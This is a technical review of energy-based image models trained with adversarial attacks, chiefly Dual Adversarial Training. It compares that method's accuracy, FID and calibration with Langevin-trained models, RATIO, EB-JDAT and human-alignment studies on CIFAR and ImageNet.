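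Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) report in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* that few Langevin-trained models achieved this. They could train networks to produce realistic images from random noise in 100 steps, but when they ran the sampler for much longer, the images became oversaturated and their energy dropped far below that of real photographs. Such a model assigns most of its probability to images unlike the data, so its energy does not define a usable density. They found the same defect in every earlier model they examined.

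The length of a Langevin step depends on the size of the gradient, which can change as the network trains. Nijkamp and colleagues found that, with little noise, training scales the gradients so that the steps just cover the gap between the starting noise and the data. If the gap is 30 units, each step becomes about 0.3 units long with 100 steps and about 0.15 with 200, so doubling the number of steps adds no exploration. PGD normalises its steps, so the designer sets the path length and training can't shorten the steps. The network can still learn gradients that make the steps double back, as may have happened with the faces.

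A companion paper, *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019), accepts the limitation. It treats the fixed number of steps from noise as the generator and discards the density. Yin, Li and Rohde generate images in a similar way. Learning a proper density was possible but took a lot of computation. Nijkamp and colleagues needed carefully tuned noise and 500 steps per update, starting from samples stored in earlier rounds. They estimate that starting from fresh noise would take about 20,000 steps.

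The two methods also weight their updates differently. Maximum likelihood gives every image the same weight, while the binary objective multiplies the update by 1 − D for a real image and by D for an attacked one. A real image with f = 5 has D ≈ 0.993, so its update is multiplied by only 0.007 and barely raises its score further. When Yin, Li and Rohde kept the PGD attack but removed these weights, the gap between real and attacked scores grew until the numbers overflowed, even at a learning rate of one millionth. Training is therefore stable largely because of the weighting.

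### One detector per class

A set of these detectors can also classify images. For *Generative Robust Classification*, Yin trained ten detectors on CIFAR-10, one for each class, and assigned each test image to the class whose detector gave the highest score. Each detector's outside images came from the other nine classes, so the method used no extra data. The networks were small, to keep their combined size close to that of the ordinary classifier used for comparison.

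Here Yin again restricted perturbations to a ball, with a radius of 0.3. A larger radius would have produced more realistic images but made the detectors worse at separating unaltered images. In a test on one class, increasing the perturbation budget in training lowered the AUC on clean images and raised it on attacked ones, the same trade-off seen in classifiers.

The ordinary classifier had a softmax output, which turns its logits into class probabilities, and had trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

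| Classifier | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten detectors | 0.3 | 88.12% | 72.27% |
| Softmax | 0.5 | 90.83% | 70.17% |

The detectors did better than the softmax classifier at a test budget well above their training budget, and their lead widened as the test perturbations grew beyond 0.5. The softmax classifier was more accurate on clean images and under small perturbations. Yin suggests that a detector has to learn what its class looks like, while a softmax classifier can rely on any features that separate the classes. The generated images fit this explanation, with an FID (lower is better) of 50.38 for the detectors and 61.84 for the softmax classifier under the same attack settings.

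Attacks on the usual classification loss work poorly against this kind of classifier, so Yin attacked each wrong class's detector separately and kept the most successful result. This makes the comparison more credible, but it still relies on a single PGD-based test, and Yin used the test set to decide when to stop training. A stronger evaluation could shrink the two-point lead at a budget of 0.5, but the widening gap at larger budgets is harder to dismiss.

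Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, found a similar pattern with Langevin training and no adversarial training. Their model classified only 49.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but under ℓ∞ attacks larger than about 13/255 it was more accurate than the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained at 8/255. This evidence is weaker than Yin's because the model ran ten sampling steps on each image before classifying it, and the 20-step PGD attack was computed without those steps. When Du and Mordatch included them, the attack became less successful, which might mean the model was robust or that the gradients through the sampler were unreliable.

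Using a separate detector for each class is practical for ten classes but not for ImageNet's thousand. Yin and colleagues later used the same objective to train a single network that handles many classes.

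## One network trained with both a small budget and no budget

Yin and colleagues call their two-loss training method Dual Adversarial Training, or DAT. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, reports the same main results and adds experiments that start from random noise. On CIFAR-10, the generative loss lowered FID from 28.41 to 9.12 and left robust accuracy unchanged. Longer attacks on the outside images lowered FID further but made the network a worse classifier.

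### Two losses in one update

DAT adds a classification loss and a generative loss with equal weight:

$$L = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{CE}(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]}_{\text{classification}}\;\underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(-E(x))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1-\sigma(-E(x_T))\big)\big]}_{\text{generation}}$$

Here x_T is an outside image after T attack steps, and E is the energy that Grathwohl and colleagues compute from a classifier's logits. If S is the sum of the exponentials of the logits, the score σ(−E) equals S/(1 + S). This is the total probability that a softmax classifier would give the real classes if it had one extra class, "not data", whose logit is always 0.

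Each update has four steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled images, distort them heavily, and attack them inside the ball to raise the classification loss.
2. Take a second batch of real images, with only light cropping or flipping and no attack.
3. Take a batch of outside images, pick a random class for each, and move each image up to T steps in the direction that raises that class's logit, with no projection.
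4. Compute both losses and update the weights once.

The attack on an outside image raises the logit of one class, not the overall score. When Yin and colleagues attacked the overall score directly, training often diverged. They suggest that choosing that class at random makes the attacked images more varied, because the network has already learned what each class looks like.

Suppose a two-class network gives an outside photograph the logits −2 and −3. S is about 0.19 and the score is 0.16, so the network already rejects the photograph. An attack aimed at the second class changes the logits to −2 and 1, which raises S to 2.85 and the score to 0.74. The loss rises from 0.17 to 1.35. The update then mainly lowers the second logit, which affects the loss about twenty times as much as the first.

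In theory, the two losses need not conflict. Yin and colleagues prove that the best logits for a real image are the logarithms of its true class probabilities. If an image has a 90% chance of being a frog and a 10% chance of being a deer, the logits are −0.11 and −2.30. Their exponentials sum to 1, so the score is 1/2, which is the value that the support theorem of Yin, Li and Rohde requires everywhere on the data.

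The proof assumes that training on attacked images still leads to the true class probabilities. This holds if the classes are so far apart that no attack within the budget can blur the distinction between them. The assumption fails in the Gaussian example with 101 features because the best robust classifier differs from the best clean one. The proof also relies on the same idealised conditions as the support theorem.

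### Starting from a robust classifier

Training has two stages. The first is ordinary adversarial training with the classification loss alone, and the second continues training the resulting classifier with both losses. Anyone who already has a robust classifier can skip the first stage. For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues started from an existing network from the RATIO project. For ImageNet, they used two networks from Salman and colleagues and a ConvNeXt-L, a more modern convolutional network, from Singh, Croce and Hein.

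Training is split into two stages partly because of batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal features by their average and spread in the current batch. It speeds up classifier training, but in joint training it made the generative loss oscillate and fail to converge. The second stage therefore freezes the averages from the first. ConvNeXt-L doesn't need this change because it normalises each image separately.

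The second stage lasts only 26 epochs on CIFAR-10, after 300 in the first stage, and between 0.4 and 1.1 epochs on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 update with 40 generative attack steps requires almost five times as much computation as an ordinary adversarial update, but the whole run needs at most 41% more computation than the first stage alone.

The table shows both budgets, with path lengths calculated from the published settings. The last column shows how much each pixel value would change if the whole path were spread evenly over them.

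| Network and dataset | ℓ2 radius, classification | Steps × size, generation | Longest path | Path per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 40 or 50 × 0.1 | 4 or 5 | 18/255 or 23/255 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 45 or 50 × 0.1 | 4.5 or 5 | 21/255 or 23/255 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3.0 | 15 or 30 × 2.0 | 30 or 60 | 17/255 or 35/255 |
| WideResNet-50-4, ImageNet | 3.0 | 30 or 65 × 2.0 | 60 or 130 | 35/255 or 75/255 |
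| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 3.0 | 110 × 3.0 | 330 | 190/255 |

For ConvNeXt-L, the longest path is 110 times the classification radius and more than twice the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. An attack that moved in a straight line could therefore turn any photograph into almost any other.

These are maximum values, because T starts small and rises during the second stage. A network listed with T = 50 has therefore spent much of its training on shorter attacks.

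To generate an image, Yin and colleagues start from an outside photograph and increase the logit of the class they want, taking larger steps than in training. They chose the number of steps for each network by trying several. The paths were 6.6 to 7 long on CIFAR-10 and about 100 to 290 on ImageNet. For every network except ConvNeXt-L, the path was longer than any training attack could produce.

### Longer attacks, better images and lower accuracy

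Robust accuracy here is accuracy under AutoAttack at the ℓ2 radius used in training. "Standard" means the classifier before joint training.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.43% | 75.73% | 28.41 |
| | DAT, T = 40 | 91.92% | 75.75% | 9.12 |
| | DAT, T = 50 | 90.72% | 74.65% | 7.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 72.16% | 47.78% | 23.59 |
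| | DAT, T = 45 | 65.76% | 45.94% | 10.73 |
| | DAT, T = 50 | 60.12% | 42.55% | 9.53 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Standard | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 |
| | DAT, T = 15 | 61.31% | 39.96% | 6.87 |
| | DAT, T = 30 | 55.96% | 37.14% | 5.28 |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-4 | Standard | 71.25% | 45.86% | 37.33 |
| | DAT, T = 30 | 64.45% | 45.84% | 6.23 |
| | DAT, T = 65 | 58.78% | 40.74% | 4.94 |

Shorter attacks account for most of the improvement in FID. On ResNet-50, attacks of up to 15 steps lowered FID by about 8 and clean accuracy by 3.6 points. Doubling the maximum number of steps, T, lowered FID by only another 1.6, while clean accuracy fell by more than five points and robust accuracy by almost three.

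The trade-off between FID and clean accuracy is steepest on CIFAR-100. Increasing the number of steps from 45 to 50 improved FID by 1.2 but reduced clean accuracy by 5.6 points. The larger number of classes may not be the only reason, because the learning rate was also nine times as high as on CIFAR-10.

Clean accuracy falls before robust accuracy does. Before joint training, ResNet-50 still classified correctly under attack 62% of the ImageNet photographs it had classified correctly without one. This share was 65% with T = 15 and 66% with T = 30. PGD-trained classifiers showed the same pattern when their budget rose from 8/255 to 16/255.

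Yin and colleagues repeated training five times for the smaller value of T on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50. The standard deviation of FID was at most 0.25 and no run diverged, so chance can't explain differences of this size. The researchers chose the checkpoint with the best FID from each run, which favours image quality over accuracy.

As in the earlier experiments of Yin, Li and Rohde, the results can't separate the effect of more steps from that of a longer path.

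Yin and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the two losses sharing features. The generative loss adapts those features to the images it trains on, which may not suit robust classification. As evidence, they cite a CIFAR-10 run that used no augmentation for the generative loss. FID was about as good as with random cropping, but robust accuracy declined.

Changing the weights of the two losses also shifts the balance between image quality and clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, weighting the generative loss 1.4 and the classification loss 0.6 lowered FID from 9.09 to 8.77 and clean accuracy from 91.88% to 91.16%. Lengthening the attack from T = 40 to T = 50 improved FID about three times as much for each point of clean accuracy lost, so it is the better way to improve the images, at least in this range.

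The network's confidence also becomes less reliable. Calibration error measures this as the average gap between how confident a network is and how often it is right. A network that is always 90% confident but right only 60% of the time has a calibration error of 30 percentage points.

| Dataset and network | Standard | DAT | DAT with longer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.39% | 1.73% | – |
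| CIFAR-100 | 4.23% | 18.35% | – |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 9.16% | 15.00% (T = 15) | 24.64% (T = 30) |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-4 | 2.66% | 20.20% (T = 30) | 34.74% (T = 65) |

Calibration improved on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet the networks became overconfident, and longer attacks made this worse. Some of the calibration error may be easy to remove, because Yin and colleagues measured it without temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all the logits by one constant and never changes the predicted class.

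### Gains from the norm and the augmentation

ConvNeXt-L seems to break the pattern. Its ℓ2 robust accuracy rose from 33.38% to 56.40% in joint training, while its FID fell to 3.29. But Singh, Croce and Hein had trained the original network against ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255, and the second stage switched the classification loss to ℓ2 attacks. Yin and colleagues also trained a version that kept ℓ∞ attacks in both losses, which makes it possible to see what the switch did:

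| ConvNeXt-L | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ accuracy at 4/255 | ℓ2 accuracy at 3.0 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞ | 78.25% | 59.40% | 33.38% | 44.46 |
| DAT, ℓ∞ | 76.58% | 57.94% | 33.40% | 4.11 |
| DAT, ℓ2 | 75.73% | 51.90% | 56.40% | 3.29 |

When training used ℓ∞ attacks throughout, ℓ2 robustness stayed at 33.4%. The 23-point rise therefore comes from training against the kind of attack used in the test, not from the generative loss. The ℓ2 network also lost 7.5 points of ℓ∞ accuracy. In both versions, the generative loss enabled the network to generate images, which it could not do before, but lowered clean accuracy by about two points. The ℓ∞ version produced grainier images with scattered bright pixels, although its FID was nearly as good.

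Augmentation explains part of the FID gain on CIFAR-10. In ordinary robust training, heavy distortions such as changed colours and masked-out squares help the classifier. They also give a generative loss a false picture of what real images look like, so DAT uses them only in the classification loss. A separate experiment at T = 40 added the two changes one at a time:

| CIFAR-10 training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
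|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.34% | 75.73% | 33.04 |
| Generative loss added, heavy distortion in both losses | 92.68% | 75.93% | 15.35 |
| Generative loss added, light augmentation for it | 91.86% | 75.66% | 9.07 |

The generative loss accounts for about three quarters of the improvement in FID, and the lighter augmentation for the rest. The small loss of clean accuracy appears only with the lighter augmentation. At this path length, attacking outside images without a ball did the classifier no measurable harm. (The standard network's FID is 33.04 in this comparison and 28.41 in the main results, so the exact shares are uncertain.)

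### How much the starting image contributes

The standard ConvNeXt-L's FID of 44.46 is the score of the unaltered outside photographs. Yin and colleagues searched for the number of generation steps that gave the best FID, and for this network it was zero, because every attack they tried made the FID worse.

Real photographs from another collection therefore reach about 44 before the network changes them. Diffusion models and other common generators start from noise or from nothing, so they don't have this advantage. Yin and colleagues acknowledge in their conference slides that starting from photographs leaves traces of the original background in the results.

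This qualifies the comparison with other generators on ImageNet. ConvNeXt-L's 3.29 matches the 3.30 of VAR-d16, a model that builds an image in successive stages, and beats two diffusion models, ADM-G at 4.59 and LDM-4-G at 3.60. Others on the list do better, including the diffusion model DiT-XL/2-G at 2.27 and a larger VAR model at 1.73.

DAT can also train without any outside photographs. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, the generative attack started from uniform random noise and took up to 105 steps of 0.4, for a maximum path length of 42. Averaged over three runs, the network had 92.05% clean accuracy, 75.03% robust accuracy and an FID of 11.98, compared with an FID of 7.57 for the network trained from photographs with T = 50. The slides by Yin and colleagues list an FID of 13.72 for the noise version, but both of its reported FIDs are far better than the standard classifier's.

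The path from noise was more than eight times as long as the path from photographs, yet the classifier was no less accurate. So path length alone doesn't determine the damage to classification. When a long attack starts far from the data, most of its steps may be needed to reach images with recognisable content.

The number of starting photographs made little difference. With ResNet-50 and T = 15, on slightly smaller images, 300,000 outside photographs gave an FID of 6.64 and 1,000 gave about 6.95. Random crops probably helped, because 1,000 photographs without them gave 8.00. Yin and colleagues expected variety to help the attacks find more false peaks in the score, as in the two-dimensional test of Yin, Li and Rohde. These FIDs suggest that 1,000 photographs provide most of the variety needed.

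### Does the small ball steady the generative loss?

DAT doesn't use the R1 penalty on steep gradients that Yin, Li and Rohde needed for larger images. Yin and colleagues argue that the classification attack makes the penalty unnecessary, because a network can't be robust to perturbations in a ball if its logits change steeply there.

Their argument uses the Jacobian J, the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every pixel value. A very small perturbation δ changes the logits by Jδ. A perturbation of ℓ2 length ε can change them by at most ε times the largest singular value of J, also called its operator norm. Yin and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Roth and colleagues that, under certain conditions, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty on this norm, with a weight proportional to ε.

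The gradient of a single logit is one row of J, so its length is at most the operator norm of J. Penalising that norm therefore also limits the gradients that R1 penalises. If this argument is right, a larger classification budget should make the generative loss steadier, but Yin and colleagues did not test this by varying ε.

They did test the effect itself on ImageNet, with ResNet-50 and T = 15. The R1 measure stayed bounded for the whole second stage, a little over 3,000 updates, when the classification loss used attacked images, but rose by orders of magnitude late in training when the loss used unaltered images. This is good evidence that the small-budget attack limits the gradients, though it covers only one network and one value of T.

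The theorem is a less certain explanation. It assumes that the ball is small enough for the network to be almost linear inside it, and that the attack takes infinitely large steps. An ImageNet ball of radius 3 is unlikely to meet the first condition, and two steps of size 2 do not meet the second. Yin and colleagues acknowledge these conditions and claim only that their measurements are consistent with the theory.

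The theorem also assumes a different loss from the one DAT uses. Its loss measures the logits with a norm, whereas DAT uses the cross-entropy, which does not change when all logits rise equally. For example, a network with two pixels and two equal logits might have logit gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3), which give an operator norm of 7. A perturbation of length 0.1 that raises both pixels equally raises both logits by about 0.5. This leaves the classification loss unchanged but also raises −E by about 0.5. The same budget can change the difference between the logits by at most about 0.14.

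So the theorem allows a network to have steep energy gradients and still be a robust classifier. The R1 curves suggest that this doesn't happen in practice, perhaps because the two losses share most of their features.

### RATIO, with a ball around outside images

RATIO, the 2020 classifier by Augustin and colleagues, has a different loss for outside images, which Yin and colleagues write as

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon_o}\mathrm{CE}\big(x',\,\mathbf{1}/K\big)\Big]$$

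where p₀ is the distribution of outside images, K is the number of classes and **1**/K gives every class the same probability. The attack tries to make the network confident about an outside image, without leaving a ball of radius ε_o. Training then pushes the network back towards an even guess.

RATIO's loss on outside images controls the differences between logits, while DAT's generative loss controls their overall size. An outside image with logits of 5 and 5 fully satisfies RATIO's loss, because each class gets 50%. In DAT, the same logits give a score of 0.997, so the generative loss would push both down strongly.

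On CIFAR-10, RATIO reached 92.23% clean accuracy, 76.25% robust accuracy and an FID of 21.96. With the same heavy distortion in both losses, DAT had an FID of 15.35, and the standard classifier had 33.04. RATIO, with its bounded attack, thus achieved more than half of DAT's improvement in FID over the standard classifier, even though its loss was not designed for generating images. On CIFAR-100, however, RATIO's FID of 24.17 was slightly worse than the standard classifier's. This comparison doesn't isolate the ball's effect, because the label for outside images differs too. Training DAT with a ball around the outside images would have isolated it, but Yin and colleagues did not do this.

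DAT also has an advantage when the attack starts from a real image of another class. Such an attack produces a counterfactual, a version of the image that the network classifies differently. On CIFAR-10, RATIO needed an ℓ2 budget of 8 to reach 89% average confidence in the target class, and the altered images had an FID of 43.18. DAT reached similar confidence with a budget of 4 and an FID of 25.53.

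RATIO is better at detecting outside images, which its loss trains it to do. The table gives the AUC for CIFAR-10 networks, first on unaltered outside images and then under an ℓ2 attack of radius 1. All three networks use their highest class probability as the detector.

| Outside images | Standard | DAT, T = 40 | RATIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 87.6% / 63.6% | 87.1% / 64.8% | 91.6% / 75.2% |
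| SVHN | 96.3% / 83.1% | 96.1% / 83.3% | 98.4% / 91.3% |
| Uniform noise | 85.0% / 79.0% | 89.2% / 82.6% | 99.99% / 99.99% |

On photographs, DAT is no better than the standard classifier, although it was trained on a large collection of outside images. DAT's energy is a more natural detector, since the generative loss trains it directly. It separated noise almost perfectly, but its AUC on unaltered SVHN images was only 80.1%.

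RATIO does not lead on every dataset. Among networks trained on CIFAR-100, DAT had the highest AUC for attacked CIFAR-10 images but the lowest for unaltered ones. Its AUC for the attacked images was 51.5%, barely better than chance, compared with 38.0% for RATIO.

### EB-JDAT, with Langevin sampling

Energy-based Joint Distribution Adversarial Training (EB-JDAT) keeps the Langevin sampling that DAT replaces. In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) first found that attacked images had nearly the same energy as clean ones in robust classifiers, while generated images had nearly the same energy as clean ones in joint energy-based models. They then designed a loss to bring the energies of clean, attacked and generated images together.

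The loss has one term for classifying attacked images, one for modelling clean images with Langevin samples, and one for closing the energy gap between clean and attacked images. For the third term, the attack starts from a perturbation of 8/255 and takes five steps that raise the energy, while a perceptual penalty discourages visible changes. Training then lowers the energy of the attacked image. Both directions are the reverse of those in DAT's generative loss, because EB-JDAT still treats the attacked image as data.

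On CIFAR-10, the best version had 92.28% clean accuracy, 64.76% accuracy under AutoAttack and an FID of 27.42. The results tables don't give the norm or radius of the test attack. The scores for older methods look like results at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so the 64.76% should not be compared with DAT's 75.75% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The FIDs are easier to compare, and DAT's 9.12 is much better.

Jiang and colleagues built this version on SADA-JEM, an energy-based model with 96.03% clean accuracy and an FID of 11.40 in their tests. Adding robustness made both clean accuracy and the images worse. DAT instead added generation to a robust classifier, and it lost much less on CIFAR-10.

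Their ablations, on a weaker base model, suggest that robustness and image quality came from separate parts of the loss:

| Terms in the loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | FID | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 91.43% | 64.34% | 38.89 | Stable |
| Without the clean-image term | 90.61% | 64.71% | 146.02 | Stable |
| Without the energy-gap term | 74.16% | 43.56% | 69.37 | Collapsed at epoch 20 |

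Dropping the term that models clean images ruined image generation but left robustness the same, so learning to generate images did not make the network more robust in this experiment. This agrees with DAT's results. Training was stable with a weight of 0.05 on the energy-gap term but collapsed at epoch 70 with a weight of 0.25. Jiang and colleagues say that training on complex, high-dimensional data remains difficult, and they tested only on the two CIFAR datasets.

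### Agreement with people in joint models

Training a network to model what images look like might make its responses to them more like people's. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with joint energy-based models trained by Langevin sampling, without adversarial training. The researchers trained series of eleven networks that differed only in a mixing weight α, from 0 for classification alone to 1 for generation alone, and compared them with people on six kinds of task.

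The best value of α was always between the two extremes. It was about 0.3 for relying on the same parts of a photograph as people do, and about 0.8 for matching how people's answers divide on ambiguous CIFAR-10 images. For the other four measures, including judging how similar two image patches look and how glossy a surface is, it was around 0.5 or 0.6.

The comparison with α = 0 is more informative than the one with α = 1, because a network trained only to generate (α = 1) has never learned the class labels and can hardly do well on tasks that require naming a class. In one such task, each picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People choose the shape about 96% of the time. The networks chose it more often as α rose, reaching nearly 70%, but the researchers considered the scores at α = 1 unreliable. The apparent peak on that task may only mark the highest α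 at which a network could still classify.

These results don't carry over directly to DAT. DAT weights its two losses equally, but this does not correspond to α = 0.5, because Chang Ortega and colleagues also rescaled the gradients of their losses. Their ImageNet networks also worked on compressed versions of the images, not on pixels. Yin and colleagues did not compare their networks with people, but the growing overconfidence on ImageNet gives some reason to doubt that longer attacks would bring a network's uncertainty there closer to human uncertainty.
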